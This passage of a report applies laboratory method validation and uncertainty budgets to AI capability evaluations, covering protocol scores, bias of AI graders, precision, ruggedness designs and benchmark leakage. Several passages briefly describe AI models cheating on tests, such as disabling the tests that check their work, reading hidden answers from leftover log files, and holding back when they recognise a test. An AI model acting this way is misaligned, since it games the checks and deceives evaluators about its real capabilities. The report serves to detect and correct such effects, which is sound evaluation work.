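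Rules about submitting answers also changed the scores. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the best one counted. Compared with counting only the first answer, this added between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it did not.

### Performance under a stated protocol

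One way to deal with this sensitivity is to make the protocol part of the measurand's definition. The measurand, here called the protocol score, is then the average score that a particular model would achieve under the conditions in the table. Changing the token budget from 10 million to 50 million would define a new quantity, just as changing the heating time would in a test of the oxidisability of water.

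Hardness is a familiar quantity of this kind. For the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a diamond cone into a metal with a small force, raises the force to 1,471 newtons, returns to the small force and measures the extra depth of the dent. The hardness is

100 − (extra depth in mm ÷ 0.002)

so an extra depth of 0.08 mm gives 60. The Rockwell B scale uses a ball and a smaller force, and a 60 on that scale indicates a much softer metal. Nobody asks which scale gives the metal's true hardness, and engineers always quote the scale with the number.

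Dietary fibre is also defined by the method used to measure it. Chemists digest a food sample with enzymes, add alcohol to separate out the soluble fibre, weigh the solids that remain and subtract the protein and ash. Older official methods leave out short carbohydrate chains that stay dissolved in the alcohol, while newer ones include them, so two correct measurements of the same loaf can give different fibre contents.

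AI evaluators could adopt this approach, which would give an accreditation assessor something definite to examine. The Network's advice on comparing models partly follows it. The Network advises evaluators to always use the same scoring rules, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know what it can do. Evaluators who do this can still define a protocol score, as long as the protocol includes the rules for adapting, such as how many prompts to try and how much to spend.

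The comparison has limits, though. Hardness laboratories around the world follow the same published procedures, whereas AI evaluators mostly follow their own. A hardness laboratory can also inspect its diamond cone, but an evaluator that reaches a model over the internet may not notice that the provider has changed how it runs the model. A fixed protocol can also become less informative over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually made better use of large token budgets, so a test capped at 2.5 million tokens could keep giving accurate scores for its protocol while missing more and more of what the models can do.

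### The most a capable user could obtain

Regulators and developers who ask whether a model is dangerous usually want a different quantity: the most that a capable user could obtain from it. This can be called the ceiling. To define it, the evaluator must first describe the user, for example a team of five security experts with $100,000 and three months. Write S(p) for the model's protocol score under protocol p. The ceiling is the highest value of S(p) among all the protocols that this team could use, and an evaluator can only try some of them, so

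highest S(p) among protocols tried ≤ ceiling

The two sides are equal only if the evaluator happened to try the best protocol. Suppose the model scores 52 with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 58 with 50 million, and 61 after a week of work on the prompt. Setting aside chance variation, the ceiling is at least 61, but these results don't rule out 75. In the lead test, more careful work narrows the range of plausible values from both sides, but here more work raises only the lower limit.

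Even the lower limit holds only if the evaluator measured the best protocol on fresh problems, since luck would otherwise inflate the score, and if the model really did the tasks. The Network lists ways in which models cheat, such as searching for benchmark answers online or disabling the tests that check their work. The intended user must also be able to apply the protocol. A hacker usually learns at once whether an attempt to break in has worked, so it is realistic to tell the model in a cyber test that it has succeeded. Someone who needs an expert question answered has no such signal, so the 25.2-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence of what that person could obtain.

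The ceiling can also rise after the test, even if the tested model stays the same. AISI points out that as the cost per token falls, more users can afford token budgets that were once too expensive. Other people may build better scaffolds, and if the developer has released the model's internal parameters, they can train it further. A statement about the ceiling therefore needs a date as well as a description of the user.

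AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget increases. A plateau is useful evidence that a test is close to the model's full capability, but it applies only to what the evaluator varied. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau may come from time limits, caps on steps or poor handling of the model's memory, and that a different scaffold might bring larger gains. Judging how far such evidence can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a separate, harder problem.

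## Which of the usual method-validation checks can be run on an AI evaluation?

An evaluator that reports a protocol score has something definite to validate. Chemists validate a method by studying a standard list of performance characteristics, such as precision and bias. Many follow *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies* (2025), a guide from Eurachem, a European network that works on the quality of chemical measurement. *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), from Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, has a similar list.

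Eurachem advises laboratories to finish developing a method before they validate it, and to set a target for each characteristic before any experiment. For the 100 security problems, the evaluator would first have to settle the prompt, scaffold and other conditions. European law sets performance targets for lead, but no law sets them for hacking scores, so the evaluator has to base them on how people will use the result. If a developer treats a model as dangerous once it solves 60 problems, the evaluator might require repeat runs to have a standard deviation of no more than 2 points, and any small change in procedure to move the score by no more than 3.

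OLAS marks trueness and uncertainty as "not applicable" for tests that give only a yes or a no. Publishing only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" doesn't exempt evaluators, because that verdict comes from a count, which still needs an uncertainty.

| Characteristic | Question in a laboratory | Question in an AI evaluation | Does the pairing hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Does anything else in the sample change the reading? | Does anything except the model's ability change the score? | Mostly |
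| Working range | Between which concentrations is the uncertainty acceptable? | Between which levels of ability does the test separate models? | Yes, though nobody sells models of known ability |
| Limit of detection | What is the lowest concentration the method reliably detects? | What is the lowest score the test reliably separates from guessing? | For the score only |
| Bias | How far is the average result from a reference value? | How far are AI graders from expert graders? | For the scoring step only |
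| Precision | How closely do repeat results agree? | How closely do repeat runs agree? | Yes |
| Ruggedness | Do small changes in procedure matter? | Do small changes in prompt, scaffold or provider matter? | Yes, for the model tested |

### Selectivity and interference

Selectivity is how well a method can measure one substance in a mixture without interference from others that behave similarly. Eurachem says that laboratories generally study it very early, because the other characteristics are of little value without it. They usually do this by comparing samples with and without the suspected interference.

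Interference can add a fixed amount to every reading or change readings in proportion, according to the more detailed Eurachem's *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (2014), which has since had a new edition. Both patterns occur in AI evaluations. Let p be the share of problems that the model would solve by its own ability, and suppose it refuses a share r of attempts because they look harmful. Its score is then

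(1 − r) × p

If a model could solve 60% of the problems but refuses a fifth of them, spread evenly across easy and hard problems, it scores 48%. Dividing by 0.8, the share it attempted, recovers the 60%. If the model mostly refuses the hardest problems, this correction gives too high a figure. Testing a version with its safeguards off is better, though the evaluator should still count any refusals that remain.

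Leaked test items distort the score differently. If a share c of the problems was in the model's training data and the model solves all of those, the score is

c + (1 − c) × p

With 10% of the problems leaked, a model with a true rate of 56% scores just over 60% and crosses the developer's threshold. Weak models gain more than strong ones: a model with a true rate of 20% scores 28%, while one with a true rate of 80% scores only 82%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores, and recommends keeping questions or answers private.

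To test whether problems leaked into the training data, an evaluator can write new problems of the same kind and compare scores. If a model solves 60% of the old problems and 50% of the new ones, this implies that about a fifth of the old ones leaked, assuming the model solves every leaked problem. The new problems might simply be harder, so the evaluator should also test a model trained before the old set was published. If that model also loses 10 points, the cause is difficulty. The comparison needs many problems. With 100 old and 50 new ones, the difference has a standard error of nearly 9 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 200 of each.

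Agents can also cheat on a hacking problem, for example by finding the hidden string in a leftover log file instead of breaking in. Chemists have a similar problem in chromatography, where two substances can pass through the equipment at the same time and look like one, so they repeat the separation with a different type of column. An evaluator could replay the model's commands on a fresh copy of the target to see whether the break-in works.

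Another check from chemistry is the blank, a sample that contains everything except the substance of interest. The evaluator can make blanks by repairing the security flaw in 20 of the problems, so that they have no honest solution. If the model still produces the string in two of them, it got the string by some other means. The rate on blanks may overstate how often the model cheats on ordinary problems, since it has more reason to look for a shortcut when there is no honest solution.

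Running a test with and without a suspected interference can reveal a large effect. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a capability test, about 16 points of the gain in score came from feedback on which answers were correct. An evaluator measuring expert knowledge would want to exclude those points.

This experiment is hardest to apply to models that recognise a test. The evaluator can remove obvious signs, such as a file called "benchmark" or a company with no staff, and compare the scores with and without them. But the evaluator cannot be sure that the model failed to recognise the cleaned-up version, whereas a chemist knows how much of an interfering substance is in the sample. Equal scores could mean that recognition makes no difference, or that the model recognised both versions as tests.

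Recognition rates from alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, can't be applied directly to capability tests. A model that notices an alignment test may behave better than usual, and its behavior is what the test measures. Recognition affects a capability score only if the model then tries harder or holds back. A model could remark on the test in most of its transcripts and still score the same as if it hadn't noticed, so the evaluator needs to know how much recognition changes the score as well as how often it occurs.

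### Working range and saturation

A method's working range is the interval over which it gives results with an acceptable uncertainty. The upper end of a benchmark's range is saturation, which the Network describes as the point where performance no longer usefully separates the highest-scoring models.

Large differences in ability produce small differences in score near the top of the scale. Suppose all 100 problems are equally hard and an improved model has twice the odds of solving each one. If the old model solved 50%, the new one solves 67%. If the old model solved 96%, the new one solves 98%. Chance variation on 100 problems is about 5 points at the 50% level and 2 points at 96%, so the gain in score is more than three times the chance variation in the middle of the scale but about equal to it near the top.

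On a single try, the best models nearly saturated Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions, which also test capability. Requiring consistent answers restored some of the range, but it changed the measurand from the chance of a correct answer to the chance of answering correctly every time.

Faulty problems lower the top of the range further. If four of the 100 problems have a wrong answer key or a target that doesn't start, a perfect model scores 96, and a model that scores 99 has probably seen the answer key.

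Eurachem recommends testing a blank and a series of samples spaced evenly across the range, at least in duplicate and in random order. Evaluators have no such series, but they can test models from weak to strong and include problems of graded difficulty that human experts have timed. The results will show where scores bunch together, but they won't place the models on an absolute scale.

Results outside the tested range need a warning. For example, AISI's 14-hour time horizon is longer than its longest task. A chemist whose strongest calibration solution contained 12 µg/l would dilute a sample that read 14 µg/l and measure it again before reporting a result. AISI would need longer tasks to bring its estimate within the tested range.

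A saturated test can still work for some purposes. If the only question is whether a model solves at least 60 problems, a score of 97 is enough to answer it. But the same test would be useless for deciding which of two models that both score around 97 is more dangerous.

### Limit of detection

The limit of detection is the lowest concentration that a method can detect at a stated level of confidence. Chemists first repeatedly measure a blank, a sample without the substance, to see how much the readings vary. They use that variation to set a critical value, and conclude that the substance is present if a reading is above it. The limit of detection is higher than the critical value, because a sample whose true concentration is exactly at the critical value would give a reading below it about half the time.

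An evaluator can easily calculate a limit of detection for a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3, and has about a 4% chance of getting 33 or more. The evaluator can therefore use 33 as the critical value. A model needs a true average of about 41 to reach 33 in 95% of tests. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, such a model knows about 21 of the 100 answers.

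For hacking problems, the blank could be a program that types random commands, which will probably score zero every time. When blanks show no scatter, Eurachem advises using a sample with a low concentration, and the nearest equivalent here is a weak model that solves a few problems. As in chemistry, the blank should go through the whole procedure, including the grader, because a grader that gives credit for an empty answer has a serious fault.

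All these figures describe what the test can detect under its own protocol, so a low score does not rule out a dangerous capability that another protocol might have drawn out.

### Bias and the use of AI graders

Bias is the difference between the average of many results and a reference value. Eurachem describes three ways to measure it: test a certified reference material, add a known amount of the substance to a sample, or compare the results with those of another method. When the method itself defines the quantity, Eurachem says comparison with a reference method does not apply, and any reference material should have a value certified by the same method. A protocol score is such a quantity, and no model comes with a certified score, so an evaluator can't measure the bias of the score as a whole.

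Evaluators can measure the bias of one important step, the grading. Many tests ask for written answers, and evaluators often use an AI model to grade them because human grading is slow and expensive. The Network says that evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and check the grader for bias and calibration.

Suppose experts and an AI grader mark the same 200 answers, with these invented results:

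| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader passes | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| AI grader fails | 8 | 108 | 116 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The AI grader and the experts agree on 180 answers, or 90%. The grader passes 42% of the answers and the experts pass 40%, so the grader's bias appears to be only 2 percentage points.

But the bias depends on how many of the answers are good. This grader passes 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. For a model that gives good answers 10% of the time, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18%, which is 8 points too high. For a model that gives good answers 70% of the time, it will be 66%, which is 4 points too low. A grader with 90% agreement could therefore understate the gap between a weak model and a strong one, in this case as 48 points instead of 60.

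The evaluator can correct for this if it publishes both error rates:

true pass rate = (reported rate − share of bad answers passed) ÷ (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For the weak model this gives (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, as it should. The correction depends on accurate error rates. With 120 bad answers in the sample, the 10% figure could plausibly be anything from about 5% to 15%, which is a wide range when the reported rate is 18%. The error rates may also change with the model under test, because a grader that was accurate on last year's clumsy wrong answers may accept this year's fluent ones. The sample should therefore include answers from the new model.

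Expert grades are not a perfect reference either. Eurachem warns that comparing a method with another gives only its bias relative to that other method, which may itself be biased. Two experts could grade some of the answers independently to test how reliable the reference is. If they agree on only 91% of those answers, an AI grader that agrees with them on 90% is about as good as the experiment can show. These difficulties don't arise when software can check the answer directly, as with the hidden string.

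### Precision

Precision is how closely repeat results agree. It is the easiest characteristic to check in an AI evaluation because, as Eurachem notes, precision studies do not need a reference value.

Repeated runs measure different kinds of precision, depending on what changes between them. Two runs on the same afternoon with the same staff and equipment measure repeatability. Runs over several weeks, with different staff and freshly installed servers, measure what chemists call intermediate precision, which is usually worse. Runs by another organisation measure reproducibility.

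Eurachem recommends an efficient design that measures repeatability and intermediate precision together, for example two runs on each of 11 days. Comparing the two runs within a day gives the repeatability, and comparing the days shows how much variation is added over time. With 100 problems and five attempts at each, those 22 runs would take 11,000 attempts. At $10 each, the average AISI paid for very long attempts, the study would cost $110,000. OLAS accepts fewer tests if the laboratory justifies the smaller number, for instance by the cost of the analysis, and allows for it in the statistics.

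Repeat runs can make an evaluation look more precise than it is. If the software reuses the model's stored answers, the runs will agree perfectly. Eurachem describes a similar problem with reference materials, which are usually more uniform than real samples and so give too little scatter. Repeating the same 100 problems also does not show how much the score would change with 100 different ones, which is a separate component of the uncertainty.

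### A ruggedness test in eight runs

Ruggedness, also called robustness, is a method's ability to keep performing acceptably when its operating conditions change slightly. Laboratories often test it by varying seven factors in only eight runs, a design that chemists associate with the statistician W. J. Youden. The American standards organisation ASTM describes such a design, under the name Plackett-Burman, in its *Standard Practice for Conducting Ruggedness Tests* (2021). ASTM suggests choosing settings as far apart as one would expect to find between qualified laboratories.

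An evaluator could apply the design to the 100 security problems with these factors:

| Column | Factor | Setting − | Setting + |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prompt | Prompt 7 | The same instructions, reworded |
| B | Scaffold | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
| C | Token budget | 8 million | 12 million |
| D | Grader | Exact string only | String in any format |
| E | Provider | The developer | A cloud company |
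| F | Test machines | 4 processors | 8 processors |
| G | Time limit per command | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |

Each run tests the same model on the same problems, with the settings in the next table. The evaluator does the runs in random order so that, for example, a gradual change at the provider doesn't look like the effect of one factor. The scores are invented.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Score |
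|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | 54 |
| 2 | − | + | + | + | − | + | − | 57 |
| 3 | − | − | + | + | + | − | + | 49 |
| 4 | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | 46 |
| 5 | − | + | − | − | + | + | + | 52 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | 52 |
| 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | + | 58 |
| 8 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | 48 |
| **Effect** | +1.0 | +6.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −3.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | |

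The effect of a factor is the average score at its + setting minus the average at its − setting. For the scaffold, the + runs are 1, 2, 5 and 7:

(54 + 57 + 52 + 58) ÷ 4 = 55.25

The − runs are 3, 4, 6 and 8:

(49 + 46 + 52 + 48) ÷ 4 = 48.75

The difference is 6.5 points. The other six factors hardly affect this comparison, because each is at + in two of the four runs with the new scaffold and two of the four with the old one, so their effects cancel out.

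The evaluator then needs to know which effects are larger than chance. Suppose ten earlier runs under identical conditions had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. An effect is the difference between two averages of four runs, so its standard error is

1.4 × √(4 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.0

With ten earlier runs, an effect must exceed about 2.2 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The effects of the scaffold and the provider exceed both this threshold and the evaluator's limit of 3 points. The token budget's effect, at 2.0 points, is just below the significance threshold. With seven factors, there is roughly a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so it would be sensible to confirm the provider's effect with a few more runs.

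When a factor has an important effect, ASTM's remedy is to modify the method or specify how closely laboratories must control that factor. Here the evaluator would fix the scaffold version and the provider in its protocol, and treat a change in either as a change of method. It would not need to fix the prompt wording, at least within the limits tested.

Changing one factor at a time would also take eight runs, one with the usual settings and one for each change, but each effect would be estimated from only two runs. Matching the precision of the Youden design would take 32 runs.

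Because the design uses so few runs, it can confuse the effect of one factor with an interaction between two others. For example, a better scaffold may make less difference when the model can use more tokens. In this layout, that interaction would show up in column G, so the 1.5 points for the time limit might not be due to the time limit at all. ASTM's solution is to add a second set of eight runs with every sign reversed. Averaging the effects from both sets removes interactions between pairs of factors from the results.

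Real methods can have several sensitive steps. In an ASTM example on measuring the acidity of dilute solutions, four of seven factors appeared to affect the result. Adding potassium chloride had the largest effect, shifting the result by about 0.08 pH units, while stirring made almost no difference.

This test carries over well from laboratory practice because it needs no reference value. An evaluator can find out that the scaffold changes the score without knowing which score is right. However, the findings apply only to the model tested. Newer models tend to make better use of large token budgets, so a budget effect of 2 points this year could be much larger next year. The evaluator would have to repeat the eight runs on later models, or at least on one model from each new generation.

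### The techniques that ISO/IEC 17025 accepts

The note to clause 7.2.2 of ISO/IEC 17025 lists six validation techniques, which OLAS reproduces in full. Four of them need no reference standard.

| Technique | Needs a reference standard? | Use for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating bias and precision with reference standards or materials | Yes | Possible for the grader, with expert grades as the reference |
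| Systematic assessment of the factors that influence the result | **No** | Tests with and without leaks, refusals, shortcuts and signs of a test |
| Testing robustness by varying controlled parameters | **No** | The eight-run design |
| Comparison with other validated methods | **No** | Possible in principle, but needs a second method that somebody has validated |
| Interlaboratory comparison | **No** | Needs another evaluator with access to the same model version |
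| Evaluating uncertainty from theory and practical experience | Partly | Experience supplies the scatter, but there is little theory to predict a score |

A laboratory need not use all six techniques, so the lack of a reference standard does not by itself prevent an AI evaluator from validating a method. The evaluator could start on the second and third techniques in the table immediately and without outside help. These would show whether the score is stable and what affects it, but not whether it is correct, which is why the two kinds of comparison are valuable.

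Comparison with a validated method is difficult because AI has few, if any, validated methods. A public benchmark may be well known without having been validated. Eurachem warned chemists in 2014 that it would be dangerous to assume that all standard methods have been properly validated. It generally trusts data from studies involving several laboratories, and has less confidence in data that appear only in the scientific literature or come from a manufacturer. The evidence for an AI benchmark is often of these weaker kinds, coming from the paper that introduced it and from scores that developers published for their own models.

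The Network tells evaluators to document what each benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is, based on how its makers built and validated it and how others have used it. It also recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible. Its recommended reading on tests of agents includes *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

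OLAS grants accreditation for in-house methods only if the laboratory has validated them by the time of the audit. It expects a file with a description of the method, an analysis of its critical points, the measured performance, a decision on whether the method is fit for purpose, and arrangements for monitoring it. An AI evaluator could fill most of that file with the experiments above. They would not establish trueness, the closeness of the average result to a reference value, which OLAS requires for methods that produce a number. To assess trueness, OLAS suggests interlaboratory comparisons, samples with a known amount of the substance added, or reference materials if available. For the overall score, an AI evaluator would have to rely mainly on interlaboratory comparisons, and find another organisation willing to test the same model.

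## How uncertain is an evaluation score?

Suppose a model solves 62 of an evaluator's 100 security tasks, and the developer's safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 60. Nobody can interpret that two-task margin without knowing how likely the model was to score 55 or 70 instead. Evaluators seldom provide this information. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

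Testing laboratories have had a common method since 1993, when seven international organisations published the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, known as the GUM. UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty in Testing* (2022) reduces it to a few steps:

1. List every factor that may influence the result.
2. Estimate how much each factor could move the result, and express that as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty.
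3. Check whether any factors move together. If they do, add their contributions directly.
4. Combine the independent contributions as the lead laboratory did, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
5. Multiply the total by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty.

The GUM allows two ways of doing step 2. In a Type A evaluation, the laboratory calculates the standard deviation from repeated observations. In a Type B evaluation, it relies on other information, such as calibration certificates, earlier data or the judgement of experienced staff. For example, an evaluator may have no repeated data on what happens when a provider changes the way it runs a model. From past incidents, it judges that such a change could move the score by up to 1.7 points either way, with every value in that range equally likely. The standard deviation of such a flat distribution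 is half its width divided by √3:

0.017 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.01

Laboratories can usually ignore an uncertainty component that is no more than a fifth of the largest one. UKAS considers the first step, listing the sources of uncertainty, the most important, because an unlisted factor is left out of the total, however large its real effect. Its list of common sources includes an incomplete definition of the test, as when a method asks for "room temperature". An AI evaluator defines its test incompletely in much the same way when it reports using "a standard agent scaffold".

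### Chance in the choice of tasks

Evaluators most often calculate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, and its size depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions that could have been in the test.

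Suppose the 100 security tasks consist of 50 that the model always solves, 26 that it never solves and 24 that it solves half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 62%. In a single run, only the 24 uncertain tasks can change the score, which therefore varies with a standard deviation of

√(24 × 0.25) ≈ 2.4 tasks

An evaluator who wants to know the generalized accuracy must also allow for the chance that another set of 100 tasks would have contained more easy ones or more hard ones. The standard uncertainty is then

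√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

Repeating the runs helps a great deal with benchmark accuracy and very little with generalized accuracy.

| Runs per task | Uncertainty for these 100 tasks (points) | Uncertainty for tasks like these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

Many evaluators divide the standard deviation of all the results by the square root of the number of questions and report the answer without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, points out that this formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. In the example, it gives 4.9 points when 2.4 would be enough. The distinction can change a conclusion, since some pairs of models in NIST's data differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but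 not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also tried the generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it makes the odds of a correct answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. They applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The scores were about the same as with simple averaging. The intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower, but the method requires extra assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check.

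The technique also separates inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. On the table task, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong, and scores varied a lot between questions. On the argument task, their answers to the same question varied more between attempts. Adding questions would therefore do the most to make the table score more precise, while extra attempts at each question would help more on the argument task.

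NIST found that the difficulty GPQA-Diamond's writers assigned to a question was only weakly related to its difficulty for the models. Evaluators who rate the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert will probably see a similar mismatch.

All of this assumes that the tasks are roughly a random sample. Evaluators rarely draw tasks from a defined population. They write the ones they can think of, or collect them from competitions, so "tasks like these" has no precise meaning, and the figure of 4.9 points probably understates the uncertainty of a claim about hacking in general.

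### Chance in the runs

Part of the uncertainty comes from the model itself. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, two runs differ in practice because servers round numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing at the same time.

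*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the variation between repeated runs, using 60,000 task attempts. It tested three models with two scaffolds each on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and ran each combination ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the developer's suggested settings. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0 the standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than at the suggested settings. On a set of 100 similar tasks it would be √5 times larger, or roughly 2 to 4 points. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the tokens, and small early differences led to different approaches.

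Other work finds less variation at temperature 0. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that the setting greatly reduces variation, and that the remaining variation affects only a handful of items, those for which the model gives two answers almost equal probability. Similarly, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that differences in hardware mattered most for tokens to which the model gave a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for near-certain ones. These results are compatible with the larger variation found elsewhere. A model that answers a grammar question in one word may never face a close choice, whereas an agent that writes thousands of tokens will almost certainly face several, and everything after the first one can change.

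Evaluators might hope that better models will make the problem go away. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. They ran every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Their measure of consistency for a task with success rate p is

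(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent solves it in all five attempts or in none, 0.36 if it solves it four times, and 0.04 if it solves it three times. Average consistency across tasks remained low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also affected some models considerably. The study covers only 191 tasks and one scaffold for each set of tasks, so it gives little evidence about how other scaffolds would behave.

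Evaluators can reduce some of this variation at its source. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, adjusted the time, processors and memory allowed for each task so that fewer attempts ended in timeouts. Evaluators can account for the remaining variation by running each task several times and reporting the spread.

Repeat runs still leave out some of the uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the NIST draft counts two sources of variation, the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of test items. According to the draft, prompt format and test environment conditions may add variation that the analysis does not capture.

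### Choices that more tasks cannot average out

An evaluator usually picks one prompt, one scaffold and one AI grader, and applies them to every task. If the grader is a little lenient, it is lenient on all 10,000 answers as much as on the first 100. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds this into the calculation. Leaving out the smaller terms, the formula is

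variance of the score = task variance ÷ N + prompt variance ÷ V + grader variance ÷ M

where N is the number of tasks, V the number of prompts and M the number of graders. Adding tasks shrinks only the first term. Suppose the choice of grader contributes a standard uncertainty of 2 points. With 100 tasks, the task component is 4.9 points and the total 5.3, so ignoring the grader does little harm. With 10,000 tasks, the task component falls to 0.5 but the total stays at about 2.1. An evaluator who ignored the grader would then report an interval about a quarter of the proper width.

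Messing estimated the terms on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The items were 141 responses from four leading models to 36 prompts. Three AI graders judged whether each response was safe, using five wordings of the grading prompt and eight repetitions. They rated 94% of the responses safe, and most of the disagreement was about the rest.

| Source of variance in the average safety score | Share |
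|---|---|
| Differences between graders overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Graders reacting differently to the wording of the prompt | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording by itself | Under 0.5% |

The three rows that involve graders account for 73% of the variance. Three graders are a small sample for estimating how much graders differ, but the share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever one Messing dropped.

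In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times what the usual calculation gave. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons. The intervals had narrowed around the average for one grader and one prompt instead of the true value.

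Reducing this uncertainty is fairly cheap. On the safety benchmark, using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single pass. Using all five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as a single pass and cut the error by only another 5%.

The same analysis gave quite different results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no grader. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt only 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt from these figures. It did not ask for a single letter, so many answers were cut off before the model gave one. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would raise the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing requires alternative prompts to keep the task, answer format and scoring the same, since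 otherwise they measure something else.

For agents, Messing treats different scaffolds as different prompts. In 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model's score varied across scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, after excluding any advantage that a scaffold gave to all models. The public leaderboard calculates its intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks, and these intervals don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

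Developers can also exploit this kind of variation. Messing estimates that a developer who entered 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best would gain about 56 rating points if one AI grader with one prompt scored them, and about 32 if the scores were averaged over three graders and five prompts.

### A worked uncertainty budget

Laboratories set out their calculation in a table called an uncertainty budget. The one below is for the model that solved 62 of 100 tasks, assuming each task ends in a written report that an AI grader marks. The figures are illustrative.

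| Source | How the evaluator estimates it | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, including chance in the runs | Type A, from √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) | 0.049 | 44% |
| Elicitation configuration | Type A, from the scatter of scores among several reasonable prompts and scaffolds | 0.05 | 46% |
| Grader | Type A, from three graders who passed 60, 62 and 64 of the reports | 0.02 | 7% |
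| Serving | Type B, from limits of ±0.017 | 0.01 | 2% |

The combined standard uncertainty is

√(0.049² + 0.05² + 0.02² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.073

and doubling it gives a result of 0.62 ± 0.15. An evaluator who counted only the choice of tasks would have reported 0.62 ± 0.10. The interval runs from 0.47 to 0.77, so the test can't show which side of the 60% threshold the model is on.

The serving component is exactly a fifth of the largest one, so the evaluator could have left it out under UKAS's rule. An assessor would probably question the 0.05 for elicitation first. That figure is somewhat larger than the 3.5 points Messing found for scaffolds alone, which seems reasonable because it also covers prompts.

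The right uncertainty budget also depends on what the evaluator claims. If the claim is about performance under a fixed protocol, the prompt and scaffold are part of the definition of what is being measured, so the choice of them adds no uncertainty.

| Claim | Components included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on these 100 tasks under this protocol | Runs (0.024), grader, serving | 0.62 ± 0.07 |
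| Score on tasks like these under this protocol | Tasks, grader, serving | 0.62 ± 0.11 |
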